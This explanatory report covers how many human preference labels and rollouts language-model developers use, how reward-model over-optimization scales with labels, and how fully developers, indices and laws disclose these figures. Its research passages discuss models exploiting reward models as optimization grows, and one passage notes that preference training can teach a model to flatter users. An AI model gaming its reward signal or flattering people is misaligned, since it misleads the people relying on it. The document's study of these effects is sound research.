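Best-of-n sampling selects one of n responses, as rejection sampling does, but doesn't fine-tune the model on it. In both formulas, α sets the early gain and β sets how strongly over-optimization reduces it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α ÷ (2β), so halving β doubles the value of d at which quality starts to decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

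More labels raised the gold score and reduced over-optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. All the projects with published human label counts used more than that, although the GPT-2 style tasks, with 5,000 labels, were not far above it. Gao and colleagues also found that using four times as many labels helped substantially, while training on the same labels four times was no better than training on them once.

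The number of rollouts, however, is a poor guide to how close a model is to the peak. For best-of-n, the divergence is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

In best-of-n sampling, raising n from 1,000 to 60,000 increases the KL divergence from the starting model only from about 6 to about 10 nats. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the square root of that divergence grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. A developer could sample many more responses per step without necessarily moving the model further from its starting point. Two runs with the same ratio of reinforcement-learning samples to preference labels can therefore carry very different risks of over-optimization.

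### How many labels, and how fresh

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tried to find a rule for the number of labels, which Gao and colleagues had not managed to describe cleanly. They propose that the largest achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed from the starting model. With a small K, the developer leaves some of the labels' value unused. Once K passes about log M, the labels become the limit, and further optimization risks making the responses worse.

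The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992 for the smallest reward model, where 1 is a perfect fit). A straight-line relationship with M fit much worse (0.571), but plain log M fit almost as well (0.990 for the same smallest model). The evidence for sharply diminishing returns is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The pattern also held when random noise changed 33.6% of the labels.

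In its simplest form, the rule implies that increasing the number of comparisons from 64,832 (OpenAI's summarization project) to 1,418,091 (Llama 2) would raise the maximum improvement by only about 13% (√14.16 ÷ √11.08). The true figure would depend on how many of the labels are relevant to a given prompt. Extra labels also brought little benefit in the 2019 cheerful-continuation test, which used human judges.

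The rule also limits how many samples per prompt a fixed set of labels can justify. Under best-of-n sampling, K is close to log n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons would justify at most about ten times as many samples per prompt. This limit doesn't directly give a safe number of training rollouts, because Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model rather than training one with reinforcement learning.

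Another problem with using their theory to decide between the two readings is that it treats the quality of each response as independent of the others, so the labels provide no information about a response that nobody compared. The theory therefore rules out a reward model's main purpose, which is to score such responses. The experiments are more persuasive because they tested the reward models on 128 new prompts and found the same pattern.

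Neither study tested what happens when a developer keeps collecting labels as the model changes. Gao and colleagues did estimate it from their formula. If a developer divides the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, the final gold score should increase by

βd log k

A second round adds 0.69βd, and a fourth adds 0.29βd. The estimate assumes α and β stay the same across rounds.

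In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with small models and another gold judge. Each round added labels for 1,000 instructions, using responses from the latest model. Improvements flattened after three rounds, roughly as the formula would suggest, although the most reliable method restarted each round from the original fine-tuned model. Some over-optimization remained after the fourth round.

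A reward model trained only on the fourth round's labels held up much better under heavy optimization than the first round's reward model. The gold score stayed positive with the fourth round's model but eventually fell below zero with the first's. Both models had the same number of labels, so the difference came from which responses the judge had labeled. Training on all four rounds together worked best, which supports Meta's decision to keep old comparisons when it trained Llama 3's reward model. This result also supports counting a project's accumulated labels, as long as the total isn't mistaken for the number of labels on the current model's responses.

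These results partly support both readings. A few thousand labels can guide far more rollouts, but only until the model has moved too far from what the reward model learned. When that happens depends on the number of labels, how recent they are, the size of the reward model and the amount of optimization. Of these, the ratio reflects at most the number of labels and, loosely, the amount of optimization. DeepSeek controlled the amount of optimization directly when it limited R1's preference rewards to 400 steps.

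The gold judges also don't account for human labels that differ from what people actually want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen, for example when labelers choose a response that only appears to meet their aims. More labels from the people who favored copied sentences in 2019, collected under the same instructions, would have taught the reward model that preference more accurately.

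## How complete and reliable the developers' figures are

Outsiders can recount the human labels for only a few of these models. For the others, they have to trust the developer's total, make their own estimate, or go without a figure. The table sorts the main projects by what outsiders can check.

| What the developer published | Projects | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data and code | OpenAI's GPT-2 and summarization projects; Tülu 3 and 3.1 | Recount the labels or pairs and repeat the training |
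| Preference data | Anthropic's 2022 assistant; HelpSteer3 | Recount the labels |
| Totals, or the numbers needed to derive them | InstructGPT; Llama 2; DeepSeek-R1-Zero; POLAR; Skywork-Reward-V2 | See whether the numbers agree with one another |
| Shares, or only some of the numbers | Llama 3; DeepSeek-R1; Qwen3; Weng and colleagues | Make rough estimates |
| No label count | GPT-4 and GPT-5; Claude 2 to Claude 4; Gemini; Gemma; Llama 4; Muse Spark | Nothing |

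Some projects fit more than one row. Llama 2 reports a total for its human comparisons but not for its rejection samples. Anthropic's 2022 paper doesn't state a total, as Chalkidis notes, but Anthropic released about 160,000 comparisons, which anyone can count.

Recent human data is scarcer. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Ai2 released Tülu 3's preference data, but the labels came from GPT-4o rather than people.

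Rollouts are harder to check than labels, even when the code is published. Anyone with enough computers can run Ai2's published commands and count the rollouts, but the number used to train the released checkpoint still comes from Ai2's own records.

### Mistakes in the published numbers

People found the known mismatches because developers had published enough detail to check. Huang and colleagues could count OpenAI's released files, and readers could compare the figures in Meta's and DeepSeek's papers against one another. Nobody can check an isolated figure, such as Meta's 10 million human-annotated examples for Llama 3, in this way, so the lack of known errors is no reason to trust it.

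None of the mismatches looks deliberate, and they are small compared with the changes in the ratio of rollouts to recorded judgments. The conflicting counts of OpenAI's summarization data differ by a factor of 2.7, and R1-Zero's rollout count would fall by a little more than half if its run had been as short as its epoch figure could imply. The ratio fell by a factor of more than 50 between InstructGPT and Llama 2's PPO runs. Missing numbers are a bigger problem than wrong ones, because including Llama 2's rejection samples might eliminate most of that drop.

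### What Chalkidis found in six model families

For *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis searched the public documentation of six model families for answers to ten questions, including who chose the model's objectives, how the developer hired annotators and how much human preference data it collected. He graded each answer from 0, for no information, to 4, for a complete account. These are the volumes he found:

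| Family | Latest version surveyed | Human preference data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | GPT-5 | about 51,000 prompts for InstructGPT; no figure since |
| Anthropic's Claude | Claude 4 | about 160,000 comparisons from 2022; no figure since |
| Google's Gemini | Gemini 2.5 | no figure |
| Google's Gemma | Gemma 3 | no figure |
| Meta's Llama | Llama 4 | about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2; no figure since |
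| Alibaba's Qwen | Qwen3 | no figure |

Chalkidis, who did all the grading himself, concludes that developers released much less information, or none, after the early projects of 2022 and 2023. That is true of the six model families he covered, but he left out DeepSeek, Moonshot's Kimi and Ai2's OLMo. In 2024, Ai2 released data and code for Tülu 3 of a kind that OpenAI never released for InstructGPT. A wider survey would probably have found some developers becoming more open while others became less so.

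His survey contains a couple of slips about quantity. He finds it unclear how OpenAI collected preferences from its customers, who supplied about 41,000 of InstructGPT's prompts. OpenAI almost certainly collected none from them, because the customers wrote the prompts and hired labelers ranked the responses. He also lists no volume for Qwen, yet his summary groups Qwen2.5 with Llama 2 as having millions of pairs. It would be safer to list Qwen2.5's volume as undisclosed.

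The closed developers kept collecting human preferences after they stopped publishing totals. OpenAI wrote that it had collected additional comparisons for GPT-4, and Google described human raters' relative preferences for the first Gemini models. Anthropic wrote in its Claude 3 documentation that it works with several data platforms, whose workers' tasks include choosing preferred outputs for training, and it made a similar statement in its Claude 4 documentation, from May 2025. None of these documents gives a number. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5, from August 2025, doesn't explain how the company used human-collected data, if it used any.

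### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures

The other systematic study, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores, which raised the average by almost 10 points.

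Earlier editions of the Index had a separate category for data labor. In 2025 it became part of "data acquisition", where three of the 12 indicators concern new human-generated data: its main sources, the instructions workers received, and the workers' pay, location and protections. The Index does not score post-training data separately.

| Company and model | Data acquisition (12 indicators) | Data properties (5 indicators) |
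|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 8% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 25% | 0% |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 17% | 20% |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | 17% | 20% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 31% | 15% |

None of the 100 indicators requires a company to disclose its number of preference labels or rollouts, so a company could get a perfect score without publishing either. It can earn the point for data size by disclosing only its number of pretraining tokens, as Meta did. Google scored higher than DeepSeek on data acquisition, although DeepSeek published enough to calculate the number of R1-Zero's rollouts and Google has published no preference count for Gemini. Timing may partly explain this, since the researchers compiled DeepSeek's report in May and June 2025, before *Nature* published the peer-reviewed article.

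The Index also omits some of the most open work on preference data. It excludes nonprofits such as Ai2, and Nvidia declined to take part the same year it released HelpSteer3.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this is an imperfect measure of growing secrecy because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several of the others stricter. Participation is better evidence of growing secrecy. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. Meta had described its preference data for Llama 2 and Llama 3 in their technical reports.

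### Who stopped publishing

Published human label counts fell after 2023 mostly because different developers were publishing them. Meta gave a total for Llama 2 but not for later models. Ai2 and DeepSeek published detailed accounts of their training but reported no human preference labels. Since Llama 2, no developer in the series has published a human label count for one model and a smaller one for its successor, so there is no documented case of a developer cutting back on human labels.

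Averages of published counts can mislead when different developers publish in different years. Suppose five developers each collect 500,000 labels in one year and 2 million three years later, while a sixth never collects any. If the five publish their counts only in the first year and the sixth publishes only in the later one, the average published count falls from 500,000 to zero, while the total number of labels collected rises from 2.5 million to 10 million.

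Whether a developer publishes its human label count probably depends on the count. A developer that needed no human labels can announce that as a finding, while one that bought millions would reveal its methods and budget to competitors. POLAR and Skywork-Reward-V2 do report human label counts from 2025, but both papers present ways to get more out of a limited number of human labels, so their authors also had a reason to publish the number.

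The rollout counts are also incomplete because the closed developers' runs are missing, and the largest count in the series is still R1-Zero's, from January 2025. If the closed developers' label and rollout counts are both higher than the published ones, the true ratio between them could be higher or lower than any in the series.

### What data suppliers' revenue can show

Developers buy much of their human data from specialist companies, whose revenues can be used to check the developers' figures. Reuters reported that Surge AI had revenue of more than $1 billion in 2024 and Scale AI had $870 million (Vinn and Hu, 2025, *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion*). Surge's customers included Google and OpenAI. Lambert's range for Llama 3's preference data has an upper end of $20 million, which is only about 1% of the two companies' combined revenue.

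A single supplier's sales are a poor guide to the whole market. Scale was losing customers by mid-2025, and some of their spending may have moved to its rivals. Its founder, Alexandr Wang, had left for Meta, and a year later Scale appointed a new chief executive as it turned toward selling AI to businesses, according to Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*.

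Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train and evaluate models, is the clearest case of growth. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) summarizes a Mercor financial document that The Information obtained. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models.

The summary also gives year-on-year growth of 70%, which is probably wrong. It would put Mercor's revenue at $361 million for the first half of 2025 and less than $253 million for the second half, so revenue would have fallen during the year. The 70% makes more sense as growth over the previous six months.

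Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $409 million for the half-year. They earn up to $100 an hour, according to Minfin's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Business Insider. The money would therefore pay for at least about 4.1 million hours.

If each comparison took five minutes, contractors could match Llama 2's 1,418,091 comparisons in about 118,000 hours, less than 3% of the hours Mercor's contractors worked in six months. If each took an hour, as a difficult legal or medical comparison might, they would need about 35% of those hours. Mercor alone could therefore have supplied more comparisons in six months than Meta collected for Llama 2, but it could also have supplied very few.

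Revenue can also grow without new human judgments. Micro1, a smaller competitor, sells some of its data to several customers, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a TechCrunch article. The company also pays people to record themselves handling household objects, which produces training data for robots. Developers don't use everything they buy, either. Lambert thinks they have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that was never used in a final model. He describes a typical small contract as costing about $500,000 and running six weeks, with quality problems most likely in the early batches.

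### What kind of work developers bought

Reporting on suppliers suggests that the market has broadened beyond comparisons. *Feeding the machine*, an article in The Verge, calls preference data "a crude signal" because a model can learn to flatter the user instead of checking its facts. Lambert says the other main uses of human data are now writing prompts and creating tasks that the best models find hard, neither of which produces preference labels.

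Suppliers also sell reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated software where a model can practice a task and be scored automatically. Mercor announced in July 2026 that it was buying Deeptune, which designs such environments. TMTPost's *谁在给大模型出题、卖题、判卷？*, from October 2026, describes rapid growth among newer suppliers, including Bespoke Labs, which sells training data and environments for agents. The article reports that another, AfterQuery, was valued at $300 million in April and $3.2 billion by September.

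Mercor's professionals also still evaluate models' answers, which could mean comparing two responses, marking one against a rubric or correcting one. The sales figures don't separate these tasks. The supplier evidence makes it very unlikely that developers stopped paying for human judgment. It is consistent with a shift away from comparisons, but also with comparisons growing more slowly than the rest of the market.

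### Reasons to mention human work or leave it out

Data suppliers have a commercial reason to stress human effort. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), announced that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion and wrote that AI is "only as useful as the human expertise behind it." Lambert says some data companies have advertised customers they never worked with.

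Developers have reasons both to disclose and to withhold figures on human data. A large amount of it can suggest quality, which may be why Meta mentioned its 10 million annotated examples and, later, its 1,000 physicians. Reporting it also invites questions about who did the work and what they earned. *Feeding the machine* reports that Surge and Scale both face lawsuits in California over unpaid wages and over classifying workers as contractors. Chalkidis calls the silence about annotators "labor obfuscation" and points to journalists' reports of annotation work outsourced to poorer countries.

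Suppliers' contracts often forbid developers to release the data they buy, according to Lambert. That could explain why a dataset is missing, but a developer might still be free to publish its size. Wan and colleagues mention copyright lawsuits as another reason for secrecy about training data, but this seems a weaker reason for preference labels, which developers mostly commission themselves.

Chalkidis also suggests more innocent explanations. Developers may now prefer to write about reasoning and tool use, or may have little new to say about human feedback. They may also have replaced much of that feedback with AI-judged preferences and verifiable rewards. Only the last explanation implies that they collected fewer human labels.

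Developers also have a reason to stress that a method used no human work, since this makes it look cheap and easy to scale. In the 2024 edition of the Index, several companies stated for the first time that they used no human labor to create training data. Such a statement can be true and still leave out the people who helped train the models that supplied the data. For example, Tülu 3 used data from GPT-4o, which people had helped train.

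### What disclosure laws require

Neither of the two main laws on training data requires a developer to publish the number of preference labels or rollouts.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The summary covers both pretraining and post-training, but it mainly describes where the data came from, such as public datasets, licensed collections, websites, users or other AI models. Developers report the amount of text only in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Llama 2's human comparisons contain about 1.4 billion tokens, assuming their average length matches that of Meta's last batch. Adding them to the 2 trillion tokens of pretraining text would leave the model in the same band.

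Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets, including those used for fine-tuning, with the number of data points and the types of labels. A developer that listed its preference data separately would reveal at least a rough size, but the law allows general ranges and doesn't specify what counts as one data point in a ranking. InstructGPT's rankings could be reported as 33,207 data points or as several hundred thousand. Developers must also state whether they used synthetic data generation, but not how many responses they sampled from models.

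Voluntary commitments haven't filled the gap either. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher on transparency than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models.
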